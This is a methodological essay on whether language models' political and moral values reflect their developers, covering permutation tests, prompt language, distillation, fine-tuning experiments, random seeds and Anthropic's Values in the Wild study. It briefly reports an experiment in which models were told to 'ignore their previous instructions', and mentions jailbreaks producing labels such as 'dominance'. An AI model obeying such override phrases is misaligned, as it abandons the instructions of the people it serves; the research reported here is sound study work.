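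The same calculation shows what the other comparisons could achieve at best:

| Comparison | Possible relabellings | Smallest one-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese and six American models | 210 | 0.005 |
| Four Chinese and five American companies | 126 | 0.008 |
| Two models from Arab countries and the other 17 | 171 | 0.006 |
| Meta's two models and the other four American ones | 15 | 0.07 |
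| Gemini and the other five American models | 6 | 0.17 |
| Qwen and the other three Chinese models | 4 | 0.25 |

The second row counts Meta's two models as one.

The study therefore has enough models to detect a large difference between China and the United States, but not a difference between Google and its American competitors. Even 0.17 is too favourable, because Buyl and colleagues chose Gemini and Grok for a closer look after seeing that their positions were the most extreme. One of the six models has to be the most progressive, and if the researcher picks that model after seeing the results, it is certain to rank first.

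The researchers would need several Google models rather than more political figures. Comparing three Google models with five from other companies would allow 56 relabellings and a smallest possible p of 0.018. The three might share training data or even a pretrained base, so they would be less informative than three unrelated models, but they would at least show whether the pattern holds for more than one release.

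The differences in how the models rate individual figures could be due to chance. If the Chinese and American labels were arbitrary, up to about 38 of the nearly 4,000 figures would still separate the two groups completely, and the published chart shows only the 40 largest differences. The real number would be lower, since models often give the same rating on a five-point scale. Chance could also fill the list with Hong Kong politicians and Soviet leaders, because a model that is favourable to one Chinese dissident is probably favourable to most of them, so a single accidental difference between the groups could produce a whole list of related names. The consistent theme suggests that the models differ in their general attitude to China, but the smallest possible p-value for that one difference is still about 0.005.

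*The culture clash with AI bots*, a Smith School of Business interview about values research, has an even smaller sample. A researcher says that in February 2025, Mistral, Claude and DeepSeek emphasized following rules more, while other models emphasized self-direction more. The researcher notes that Mistral is French and DeepSeek Chinese, and suggests a possible cultural influence, but warns that nobody outside the companies knows what data the models were trained on. One model from each of those countries isn't enough to distinguish a national influence from a peculiarity of that model. Claude, an American model, also emphasized rules, which doesn't fit a national explanation very well.

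### The language of the prompt

The comparison between China and the United States has enough models, but the language changes along with the country, so a language difference could explain some of the study's most striking results. The comparisons between companies in one country use a single language, but they have too few models.

It also affects the regional averages, because models from different regions answered in different languages. The following shares are calculated from the paper's list of supported languages:

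| Region | Arabic | Chinese | Russian | English, French or Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab countries | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| China | 8% | 33% | 8% | 50% |
| Russia | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Western countries | 12% | 12% | 12% | 64% |

The table leaves out the Israeli model Jamba, but including it would hardly change the last row. The list contains 68 combinations of model and language, nine fewer than the paper reports, so the exact shares may differ somewhat.

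If every model, wherever it comes from, scored feminists 0.10 points lower in Arabic than in the other languages, the average for Arab countries would fall by 0.05 points and the Western average by only 0.012. This would produce a regional difference of almost 0.04 points between models that behave identically. Buyl and colleagues did find that the prompt language matters. Respondents answering in Western languages were towards the progressive end of the first component, and the others were towards the conservative end. The journal version acknowledges that language and region are "closely intertwined".

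The published data would allow a better comparison. All 19 models support English, so the researchers could compare models from different regions using only their English answers. They could also compare the Chinese answers of the four Chinese models with those of Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and Grok. Eight models can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways, so the smallest possible p-value would be 0.014. If the Chinese models still criticised dissidents more, the language of the prompt could not be the reason.

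Other studies suggest that the language of a question can affect the answer as much as the choice of model. In *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu gave GPT, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen 260 items from the World Values Survey in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese. The answers clustered by language more than by model, even though two of the models are American and two are Chinese.

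Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave the Political Compass to five models in English, Spanish and French. Of the ten pairs of models on each axis, between four and five were ranked in the opposite order in Spanish or French compared with English. Two random orders of five models would disagree on five pairs on average, so the English order predicted the others very poorly. However, some reversals involved models with almost the same position, where a small change is enough to switch the order.

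Levy Yeyati and colleagues sent each statement in a separate request and repeated the test four times at temperature 0.5. Since the spread over four runs reflects only random sampling, they also matched the answers statement by statement and examined how sensitive the results were to the choice of statements. They also tried independent translations, paraphrases and a second political test. The models still gave different results in different languages, but some shifts changed in size and, in some cases, direction.

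Not every study finds such large effects. Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite Weeber and colleagues, who found very few significant differences between five Western European languages in answers to 239 statements from voting advice applications. Weeber and colleagues included only the six of 15 models that passed their robustness checks, and these checks may have excluded some of the models most likely to change their answers. The five languages are also more closely related to each other than English is to Chinese. Their result therefore helps little in judging the comparison between Chinese and American models.

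One reason for a language effect could be that governments influence what people publish. Mediafax's *ChatGPT are o orientare politică vizibilă* summarises a study in *Nature* which found that the same model can answer differently in different languages, and that answers tend to be closer to the government's official positions in countries with little press freedom. An American model may therefore sound more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese even if nobody at the company intended it.

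### Training text, size and shared ancestry

Even in a single language, models differ in the text they learned from. Buyl and colleagues suggest that YandexGPT, which supports only Russian and English, may reflect Russian texts more strongly because they make up more of its training data. Its makers presumably included a lot of Russian text because their customers speak Russian. This would be an implicit choice, and a Russian company whose staff had quite different politics might make it too.

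Talkie, a language model trained only on texts published before 1931, shows how far a model's values may be from those of its makers. It was one of 25 models to which *The Economist* gave questions from the World Values Survey in June 2026. Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026) reports that Talkie was the only one outside the half of the map associated with tolerance and self-expression, and that it was more conservative and less secular than the rest. Talkie's developers presumably don't share the social attitudes of 1930. One model isn't enough to determine how much of the difference comes from the old texts, but the texts are a more likely explanation than the developers' opinions.

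Size is another possible explanation for the differences between models in the study by Buyl and colleagues. Jais and Silma, the two models from Arab countries, were at the conservative end of the first component, but they were also among the smaller models, with 30 billion and 9 billion parameters. Every American model whose size the paper gives has at least 90 billion. Jais and Silma also gave half of their answers in Arabic. Teuken, a German model with 7 billion parameters, was an outlier because it often returned "very negative". Smaller models may also have learned less about obscure figures and have more answers removed by the quality check, so that their averages cover a different set of people. Comparing only models of similar size would reduce this problem but leave even fewer models.

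Models can also resemble each other because one has learned from another's output. Developers often train a model on a stronger model's output, which is called distillation, and model-written text has become common on the web. Parikh mentions that DeepSeek trained a chat model on the output of its own reasoning model. When a model learns from another company's model, it can pick up some of that model's habits, so a similarity between the two is weak evidence that their makers have similar values.

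Distillation also reduces the number of independent models. If three of the four Chinese models had learned most of their political attitudes from the same teacher model, there would effectively be two independent Chinese models instead of four. With six American models, there would then be 28 possible relabellings, so the smallest possible p-value would be 0.036. Some companies also start from another company's open base model, which makes it debatable who the maker is.

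### Models from the same laboratory

If models reflect their makers, two models from one company should generally be more alike than two from different companies. Parikh tested this with the one-word answers of 105 models. He excluded the most popular answer in each category and gave more weight to rare ones, since two models that both name an unusual cheese have more in common than two that both say "cheddar". Models from the same family shared more of these answers than models from different families, by 6.01 on his scale.

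Some of this difference would arise anyway, because some families avoid the most popular answers more than others. Parikh therefore replaced the answers at random with others of similar popularity and recalculated the difference 1,000 times. The average was 2.66, with a standard deviation of 0.04, so chance does not plausibly explain the observed difference of 6.01. Of the 93 models in families with at least two models, 56 were most similar to another member of their own family, compared with about 43 expected under the same procedure.

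Makers therefore seem to leave recognisable but modest traces. For 37 of the 93 models, the closest match came from a different family. Parikh also tested all 5,460 pairs of models and found none that shared significantly more rare answers than expected, although he warns that 96 categories are too few to detect a similarity between just two models. Shared preferences on subjects such as cheese are also weak evidence of an ideology, and models in the same family may share a pretrained base or the same training examples.

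Models from the same laboratory can differ greatly on Parikh's measure of conformity, which is the average surprise of a model's answers in bits. Each additional bit means that the answers are half as common among the other models. The 53 models from leading American laboratories averaged 1.54 bits and the 27 from Chinese laboratories averaged 1.59. DeepSeek's v3-0324 scored 1.61 and its v3.2 scored 3.23, although both descend from the same pretrained base. The difference between these two models is more than 30 times the difference between the two countries' averages. Most of the gap between the models comes from v3.2 varying its answers more, since it shrinks to 0.55 bits with greedy decoding. The countries' similar averages don't rule out national differences in values, because two groups can be equally conventional on average and still depart from the usual answers in different directions.

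*The Economist*'s survey, *AI models' values are very different from most people's*, placed the models on a map with two axes, one from traditional to secular values and the other from a concern with economic and physical security to self-expression. Newstream's *The Economist zkoumal hodnoty modelů umělé inteligence* quotes the magazine as saying that the answers were in English, so differences in prompt language can't explain the results. According to Il Post, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash were further towards self-expression than Sweden, the most extreme country on that axis.

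The investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) reports that GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 were almost in the same place, while DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash were at opposite ends of the axis from traditional to secular. If this is right, knowing that a model comes from DeepSeek tells us little about its position on religion and authority. Plisiecki and colleagues similarly found GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-Pro far apart on the main dimension of their questionnaires.

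A few pairs are weak evidence. Twenty-five models form 300 pairs, and some pairs from different companies will be close together by chance. R1 and V4 Flash also belong to different generations, and their maker's aims may have changed between them. Won and colleagues found that V4 Flash answered B in 95% of runs when it had little room to reason. If *The Economist* did not vary the order of the options, part of V4 Flash's position could come from a similar tendency to pick the same letter.

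Tunguz attributes similarities between models to shared training data and similar human raters, and differences to different choices in post-training. Both explanations are plausible, but the survey tests neither. The article passages quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026) likewise say that users must trust a few giant firms to instil appropriate values. That assumes the firms have a good deal of control over the values their models express, which the placement of two DeepSeek models at opposite ends of an axis doesn't obviously support.

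A better analysis would use all 25 positions. A researcher could calculate the intraclass correlation with laboratories as the groups, then shuffle the laboratories' names among the models many times to see whether the correlation is larger than expected by chance. Unlike the comparison of Gemini with five other models, this test uses every laboratory with more than one model and does not depend on which laboratory looks most extreme.

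### What it means to reflect a creator's ideology

The paper's title could mean that models resemble their makers, or that the makers' ideology caused the models to be as they are. To show the first, one would need to know the makers' ideology, which Buyl and colleagues did not measure. They know where each company is based and rely on common assumptions about the rest. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, was careful about this when Dolan interviewed him for *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (2026). He said that the models' viewpoints align with "what are commonly perceived to be" their creators' views.

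These perceptions are a weak standard because it is easy to find a match after seeing the results. Many people would have predicted the study's finding that Gemini is more progressive than Grok, but fewer would have predicted its finding that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models are ideologically similar to xAI's, and Meta's to Google's. A stricter test would rank the companies beforehand, for instance by their employees' political donations, and then check whether the models follow the same order. The five American companies can be ranked in 120 ways, so a perfect match would have a p-value of 0.008.

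The second reading needs evidence about causes. Buyl and colleagues argue that the regional differences point to design choices, not merely to the text available in each language. But they list the selection of training text among those choices, and because they did not separate region from language, the text alone could explain much of the pattern. In both versions they say they "did not aim to identify the causes" of the differences, since most companies publish too little about how they build their models. Yet they worded the abstract slightly more confidently in the journal version. In the preprint, they wrote that a model's stance "appears to reflect" its creators' worldview, and in the journal, that the results "suggest that" it "reflects" that worldview.

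Readers will probably take the title as a causal claim. Dolan writes that the differences between Gemini and Grok indicate that corporate culture influences how models are designed and behave. That may well be true, but the study has only one model from each of the two companies, and the models also differ in training data and methods. Experiments that train the same base model in different ways can hold some of those differences constant. De Bie also told Dolan that the effects "may be relatively small when considered in isolation", although he expects them to matter when very many people use the same models.

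## The same base model trained in different ways

Models from different companies differ in their training text, size and fine-tuning, so comparing them can't show which difference produced a particular answer. A researcher can avoid this problem by training two copies of one base model identically except for one decision, such as which example answers to use. Any difference between the copies must come from that decision or from random variation in training, and repeating the training with different random seeds shows how large that variation is.

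Comparing versions of the same base model trained in different ways directly tests whether something was a designer's choice in the sense defined earlier. Parikh's account of OLMo's preference for "serendipity" is missing this step.

In an early experiment of this kind, Feng, Park and colleagues (*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, 2023) continued the pretraining of two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from Reddit or news sites. They then gave each version the Political Compass test, which scores social attitudes from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative). Training on left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03, but most shifts were much smaller. The Reddit collections changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 on average, and the news collections by 0.64. The researchers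 generated GPT-2's answers with ten random seeds, which averages out randomness in sampling the answers but not chance differences between training runs.

### Stances at each stage of fine-tuning

More recent experiments look at the later stages of training. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) started with four base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3. They saved copies of the models, called checkpoints, at regular intervals during training and questioned each one.

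The questions come from PRISM, a collection of prompts that people in 75 countries wrote for chatbots. The researchers selected 50 questions on each of 11 topics, including abortion, immigration and the death penalty. One example is "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" A checkpoint answered each question five times in free text at temperature 0.7. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. The researchers averaged the probabilities GPT-4o gave to the three labels over all the answers on a topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%.

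They fine-tuned each base model separately on two public datasets. WildChat consists of real conversations between people and OpenAI's chatbots, and Alpaca of instructions and answers that an older OpenAI model generated from 175 human examples. The table shows how the average probability of two stances on immigration changed in the smaller Llama model:

| Fine-tuning data | Change in neutral | Change in support |
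|---|---|---|
| WildChat | +0.38 | not stated |
| Alpaca | +0.01 | +0.15 |

The shift towards neutrality happened in the first 9% of training on WildChat. Across the other base models and topics, answers were also generally more neutral after training on WildChat and more supportive after training on Alpaca.

The datasets lean the same way as the models trained on them. When Bhatia and colleagues classified the examples related to their questions, 72.3% of those from WildChat were neutral and 67% of those from Alpaca were supportive. But in a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals or near-refusals rather than balanced answers, so a model trained on them may mainly learn to avoid the question.

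Since everything else was the same, the choice of dataset must have caused most of this difference. But the datasets differ in more than their stances, so the experiment can't show which feature was responsible. WildChat has over five times as many training examples as Alpaca, and its prompts come from real users. Isolating the effect of the stances would require keeping the same prompts and changing only the answers.

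### Preferred answers that differ in values

Bhatia and colleagues did something close to this in the next stage, preference optimisation. They compared three methods:

- PPO trains a separate model to score answers, then adjusts the language model towards high scores, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point.
- DPO directly raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model.
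- SimPO is similar but needs no frozen copy, and its pull weakens once the preferred answer is ahead by a set margin.

They first used two common public datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and concluded that preference optimisation changed the models' values very little. They attributed this to the data, in which the two answers in most pairs took nearly the same stance and differed mainly in style or length.

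Some of the reported changes are larger, however. After training on UltraFeedback, the probability of a supportive answer on immigration rose by 0.11 with PPO and by 0.18 with SimPO, more than the 0.15 that fine-tuning on Alpaca produced. On climate action, SimPO raised support by 0.27. These results fit the conclusion that SFT usually has the larger effect, but the researchers understate the changes when they describe "minimal to no" drift.

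To test their explanation, the researchers created pairs of answers that differed clearly in values. For each of 9,453 prompts, they had another model write one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. They marked the supporting answer as preferred in one version of the data and the opposing answer as preferred in the other. Only these labels differ between the two versions, which makes this the cleanest comparison in the study.

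The table shows how much the probability of the preferred stance changed in the smaller Llama model, which had already been through SFT on WildChat:

| Topic | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Support | −0.01 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Climate action | Support | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| Climate action | Oppose | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
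| Immigration | Support | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Death penalty | Support | 0.00 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| Death penalty | Oppose | 0.14 | 0.81 | −0.01 |

With DPO, swapping the labels alone determined whether the model almost always supported abortion or almost always opposed it. Bhatia and colleagues write that DPO strengthens stances the model already leans towards but only partly establishes those it doesn't. This fits the immigration results but not the abortion results, where the probability of opposition rose by 0.90, so opposition must have become the dominant stance.

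The wider gap in values clearly made a difference for DPO, which had raised support for climate action by only 0.01 with UltraFeedback. The explanation is less convincing for PPO and SimPO. Apparently in the same model, PPO raised support by 0.20 with UltraFeedback but only 0.05 with the new pairs, and SimPO raised it by 0.27 with UltraFeedback and 0.24 with the new pairs. UltraFeedback is over six times as large, which may have more than made up for its narrower gap in values.

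The differences between the three methods are also hard to interpret because the researchers used different learning rates, which determine how large each adjustment to the model is. They set the rate 20 times higher for DPO than for PPO or SimPO. They took these values from earlier recommendations, so the results may be a good guide to common practice. But PPO might have moved the model further at a higher rate, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the learning rate.

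### Eleven mixtures of two groups' opinions

Alpaca and WildChat contain an uncontrolled mix of opinions. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) controlled the mix exactly. They used multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys and compared three pairs of American groups: Democrats and Republicans, people with and without higher education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. They kept only questions on which the two groups' most common answers were on opposite sides of the scale. This left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion.

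The researchers used half of the questions in each set for training. With the help of a language model, they wrote 25 variants of each of these questions and attached one group's most common answer to each variant. They varied one group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, which gave 11 versions of the data. They kept the other half of the questions out of training to test whether the models had learned something more general.

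Three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families, went through five training paths. Every path began with SFT, and four continued with DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. In GRPO, the model generates several answers to a prompt and learns to favour those that score better than the others. Here an answer scored well if it matched that of a randomly chosen group, with each group's chance of being chosen equal to its share of the data. All stages before the last used an even mix of opinions.

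The researchers measured the result with an agreement score. If n₁ is the number of questions on which the model gives the first group's most common answer, and n₂ the number on which it gives the second group's, the score is

n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

For example, a model that matches Democrats on 70 questions, Republicans on 28 and neither on 2 scores 70/98, or 0.71. If 60% of its training answers were Democratic, it has amplified the imbalance by 11 percentage points.

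These are the average amplifications for each path, calculated from the published figures for all three models and all three pairs of groups:

| Training path | Questions used in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | 16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | 4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | 12.9 | −8.8 |

On questions used in training, the models favoured the larger group more than the data did. On new questions, they still moved towards that group, but usually by less than its share of the data would suggest.

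Much of the amplification arises because the researchers recorded only the most probable answer, as greedy decoding does. If 60% of the training answers are Democratic and are spread at random over the 25 variants of each question, the Democratic answer will be the more frequent one on about 85% of the questions. A model that always gave the more frequent answer would therefore score 0.85. The Llama model scored 0.72 after SFT on this mixture.

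When Liu and colleagues used the probabilities of all the options instead, the amplification was smaller on every path, especially after SFT alone. It largely disappeared when they trained the models to write out reasoning before choosing an answer, and the agreement score then roughly followed the mix of opinions in the data.

### What an earlier stage leaves behind

Liu and colleagues also tried to remove a political leaning by further training. They started with 11 versions of the Llama model whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. A second round of SFT brought all 11 to an even score when between 40% and 60% of the new answers were Democratic. After DPO with an even mix, the models stayed close to where they had started, and the most one-sided ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach an even score. With DPO followed by GRPO, four of the 11 didn't reach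 an even score with any mix.

Both studies find that SFT data strongly influences a model's answers and that the effect of later preference training depends on what the model learned during SFT. They also find that DPO can change the model's answers considerably if the preferred and rejected answers express different views.

A weakness of both studies is that they used different learning rates for different training methods. Liu and colleagues set the rate for SFT 40 times higher than for DPO and GRPO, which could partly explain why SFT was so much better at overwriting an earlier leaning. Bhatia and colleagues set the rate for SFT 40 times higher than for PPO and SimPO but only twice as high as for DPO, and DPO was the preference method that changed stances most. Both experiments would be worth repeating with several learning rates for each method.

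An early training stage can affect how easily a model's answers change, even when it no longer affects the model's score. Liu and colleagues told Llama models to ignore their previous instructions and pick the other side's answer. Models that had favoured Democrats since the first stage switched 14% of their Democratic answers to Republican ones. Models that were neutral after the first stage and became Democratic in the second switched 39%. The two groups could still have scored as equally Democratic on a questionnaire given only to the finished models.

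### Opinions or option numbers

Another result in the same study makes its main finding harder to interpret as a change in values. Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the options but kept the numbers ascending, so the original option 1 became the last option. In most cases this also reversed the trend. The more Democratic answers a model had been trained on, the more often it now gave the Republican one.

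This is what would happen if the models had learned option numbers instead of opinions. For example, a model might learn to answer "1" to a question about gun laws because Democrats chose option 1. If option 1 is now the Republican answer and the model still replies "1", its answer counts as agreeing with Republicans. Replacing the numbers with letters also weakened the effect, slightly after SFT alone and much more on other training paths.

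The results on new questions are open to the same doubt. In the religion set, the evangelicals' most common answer had the higher number on 67% of the training questions. If the new questions are similar, a model could agree with evangelicals on about two thirds of them just by choosing the higher-numbered answer.

The training data still caused the answers to change, so the causal claim is sound. But it applies to only one way of presenting the questions, and the result does not hold when the option order changes. Shuffling the options in the training examples would have made it much harder for the models to succeed by learning option numbers. Bhatia and colleagues avoid this problem because their models answer in free text.

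The study has no usable measurement of the base models because their answers also depended on the order of the options. All three chose the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions in every set, so the researchers did not treat those answers as opinions.

### Twenty ways to label six models

A comparison of training recipes needs several runs of each recipe with different random seeds. The seed determines the order of the examples and the starting values of any newly added parameters. In GRPO, it also changes which answers the model samples and learns from. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of cognitive biases in language models, notes that comparisons over several seeds are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive.

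Liu and colleagues ran the party experiment with three seeds for every model, path and mixture. The typical standard deviation of the agreement score between seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and path, and was 0.042 for the Llama model after SFT alone. Raising the Democratic share of the data from 40% to 60% moved that model's score from 0.26 to 0.72, a change about 11 times as large, which random variation between seeds can't plausibly explain. The difference of about one point between the average amplification after SFT alone and after SFT with DPO is too small to interpret. The researchers did not repeat the education and religion experiments with other seeds.

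The permutation test used earlier for Chinese and American models also works for training runs. Suppose a team trains three models with recipe A and three with recipe B. There are 20 ways to assign the labels to the six models. Even if all three A models score higher than all three B models, the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, because the assignment with all three B models on top is equally extreme.

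| Seeds per recipe | Possible labellings | Smallest two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

The table leaves out the number of questions because asking 10,000 instead of 100 makes each model's score more precise but doesn't increase the number of models, which is still six. With one run of each recipe, the test can't show that the recipe made a difference, because the two models might have differed even with the same recipe.

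A t-test, which assumes normally distributed scores, can reach significance with only three seeds per recipe. If the standard deviation between seeds is 0.04, the two recipes' averages must differ by about 0.09 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. If it is 0.076, as on the most variable path in Liu and colleagues' study, they must differ by about 0.17.

Another solution is to spread the runs over many values of the same decision. A researcher can train one model on each of 11 mixtures, with one group's share of the answers rising from 0% to 100%. The 11 models can be placed in 39,916,800 different orders, so if the agreement score rises at every step, the two-sided p-value is about 0.00000005. This tests only whether the score tends to rise or fall with that group's share. To compare two particular mixtures, the researcher still needs several runs of each.

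Bhatia and colleagues describe no repeated training runs, so the confidence intervals in their charts don't include variation between runs. They did train four base models on both datasets. But even if all four differ in the same direction, a sign-flip test gives p = 2/16, or 0.125, and models from the same family may not be fully independent. The shifts are large and consistent enough that they are unlikely to be due to chance, but smaller differences in the results could easily come from the random seed.

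How much the seed matters varies so widely that researchers can't borrow an estimate from another study:

- In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the researchers trained five models that differed only in their seeds. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. Fine-tuning nevertheless made the models more harmful in every case.
- The researchers behind *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained a model with 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek. Scores varied more between three seeds than they did with any change of data or recipe, yet all three models reasoned entirely in Greek.
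- *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) reports a standard deviation of only 0.003 between three seeds in how fine-tuning changed a model's internal representation of social groups. The averages for the two datasets were 0.291 and −0.051.

The Greek experiment also shows that the seed can affect one property of a model without affecting another. A study of values should therefore measure how much each score it reports varies across seeds.

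### Cause and intention

A training experiment can show that a decision caused a value without showing that anyone intended it. Developers use datasets like WildChat and Alpaca mainly to teach models to follow instructions. Someone who chose WildChat for its realistic conversations would also get a model that rarely takes sides on immigration. In the terms used earlier, this is an implicit choice.

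OpenAI may still have intended the neutrality. Bhatia and colleagues think it comes largely from GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model used in many of the conversations, which often refused to take a position. If OpenAI trained it to refuse, the habit would be intended in GPT-3.5 but not in a model that another team fine-tuned on those conversations.

Values can spread through data that contains no opinions. Liu and colleagues had pairs of their Llama models, one favouring each group, answer questions on general knowledge, language and arithmetic. They then trained smaller models on those answers alone. On the survey questions used to train the originals, the agreement scores of the two originals in a pair differed by 62.8 points on average. The scores of the smaller models differed by 1.5 to 5.6 points, depending on the model. The effect is weak, but checking the training examples for political content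 would not have prevented it.

Asking what percentage of a value comes from each stage is also misleading. Suppose a model strongly favours Democrats after SFT, and DPO with an even mix of opinions leaves it that way. More balanced SFT data would have prevented the leaning, and more Republican answers in the DPO data might have done so too. Both decisions pass the counterfactual test, and there is no single correct way to divide responsibility between them. Researchers making a causal claim should name the alternative they are comparing against, such as using Alpaca instead of WildChat.

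Neither study measures how much pretraining contributes, because each compares models that started from the same base and so share the same pretraining. Bhatia and colleagues explicitly leave this question to future work. Feng and colleagues' experiment suggests that pretraining text can matter, although they trained existing models further on partisan text rather than training new ones from scratch.

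These results may also not apply to commercial models. The main experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters and one or a few datasets at a time. Companies train much larger models on many datasets, often in several rounds, and can change the answers again with a system prompt.

Some additional experiments make it more plausible that the results hold outside the laboratory. Liu and colleagues still found amplification when they mixed the opinion data with five times as many general knowledge questions, and when they started from models that already followed instructions. Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 post by Engels and colleagues, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, as reporting a similar pattern for safety. That would extend part of the finding to a commercial model, though not specifically to its political or moral views.

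Only the company that makes a commercial product has the base model and data needed to run the full test on it. The company could start from a checkpoint saved just before the stage in question, instead of repeating all of the training, and continue with and without the suspected dataset, using at least four seeds for each version. Replacing the dataset with a neutral one of the same size would be better than leaving it out, which would also reduce the amount of training.

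## Measured values compared with developers' written instructions

To find out whether developers wanted the values their training produced, we need evidence of their aims, which some of them publish. OpenAI has a Model Spec, which gives detailed rules and examples for how its models should behave, and Anthropic has a similar document called a constitution. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has published system prompts for its chatbot Grok. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, points out that developers disclose only part of the process, so an outsider usually can't tell which step produced a given answer. But anyone can compare a published document with what the model does.

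### Values in Claude's conversations

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, looked for values in what Claude writes to ordinary users. The researchers, who worked at Anthropic, sampled 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's replies depended mainly on interpretation rather than facts.

They defined a value as any normative consideration that seems to influence a reply. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read each conversation and gave it short labels. For example, if a user complains that their job doesn't suit them and Claude suggests reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency". This produced 3,307 different values, with about four labels per conversation. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). Human reviewers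 found that the labels accurately described the conversations 98.8% of the time.

Anthropic trains Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless. Huang and colleagues found that many of the labels fit under one of these aims, such as "accessibility" under helpfulness, "historical accuracy" under honesty and "child safety" under harmlessness. They write that this helps establish that the system generally behaves as intended.

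The match is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the three aims are so broad that almost any acceptable reply serves at least one of them. A company with no such document would probably also produce an assistant that is often helpful and clear. The study has no comparison with another company's model, so it doesn't show how close a match to expect without the document.

Claude's refusals are a better test, since a model that simply went along with users would not refuse. Claude strongly resisted the user's values in 3.0% of conversations, typically when users wanted harmful or explicit content that Anthropic's usage policy probably forbids. The researchers also found a few labels that clearly contradict Anthropic's aims, such as "dominance" and "amorality". Each was rare, at under 0.16%, and some may have come from jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's training.

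### When the developer's own model does the labelling

Most of the conversations came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the model was largely labelling its own replies. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it may be inclined to find helpfulness because its training emphasised helpfulness, but say it may also be better than other models at recognising the principles behind Claude's replies.

The human check doesn't settle this, because several labels can be accurate at once. When Claude does what a user asks, "helpfulness" fits, but so might "obedience". A reviewer who sees only "helpfulness" will probably accept it. Contreras also found that language models' ratings matched models' self-descriptions better than people's ratings did, which is another reason for caution.

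The labels also depend on the prompt. When prompted to identify values that users had stated explicitly, the model found none in 54.9% of conversations and at least one in the other 45.1%. When the same model was prompted to label how Claude had responded to users' values, its results implied that there were values to respond to in 64.3% of the same conversations. The gap may exist because the second prompt did not require explicit statements.

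If Claude, when labelling replies, finds helpfulness five percentage points too often in every kind of conversation, the overall frequency is wrong by five points, but a comparison between two tasks is hardly affected. The match with Anthropic's aims depends on the overall frequencies. To check that match, the researchers could mix in replies from other companies' models, remove all names, and have people and several companies' models label everything. If helpfulness turned up equally often in every model's replies, its frequency in Claude's would be little evidence that Anthropic's document had shaped them.

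### The chi-square test

Huang and colleagues used a chi-square test to find out which values go with which tasks. The test compares the observed counts in a table with those one would expect if the rows and columns were unrelated. Here is an invented example with 1,000 conversations:

| Task | "Healthy boundaries" | No such label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship advice | 20 | 80 | 100 |
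| Anything else | 30 | 870 | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The label occurs in 5% of all conversations. If it had nothing to do with the task, we would expect it in 5% of the 100 conversations about relationships, or 5 of them. The general formula for an expected count E is the row total times the column total, divided by the grand total. The other three expected counts are 95, 45 and 855. The statistic adds up the squared differences between the observed counts O and the expected ones, each divided by the expected count:

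χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Each observed count differs from its expected count by 15, so χ² = 225/5 + 225/95 + 225/45 + 225/855 = 52.6. For a two-by-two table, any value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

In a table with thousands of values and many tasks, a single χ² shows only that some association exists somewhere. The adjusted residual shows where:

r = (O − E) / √(E × (1 − row share) × (1 − column share))

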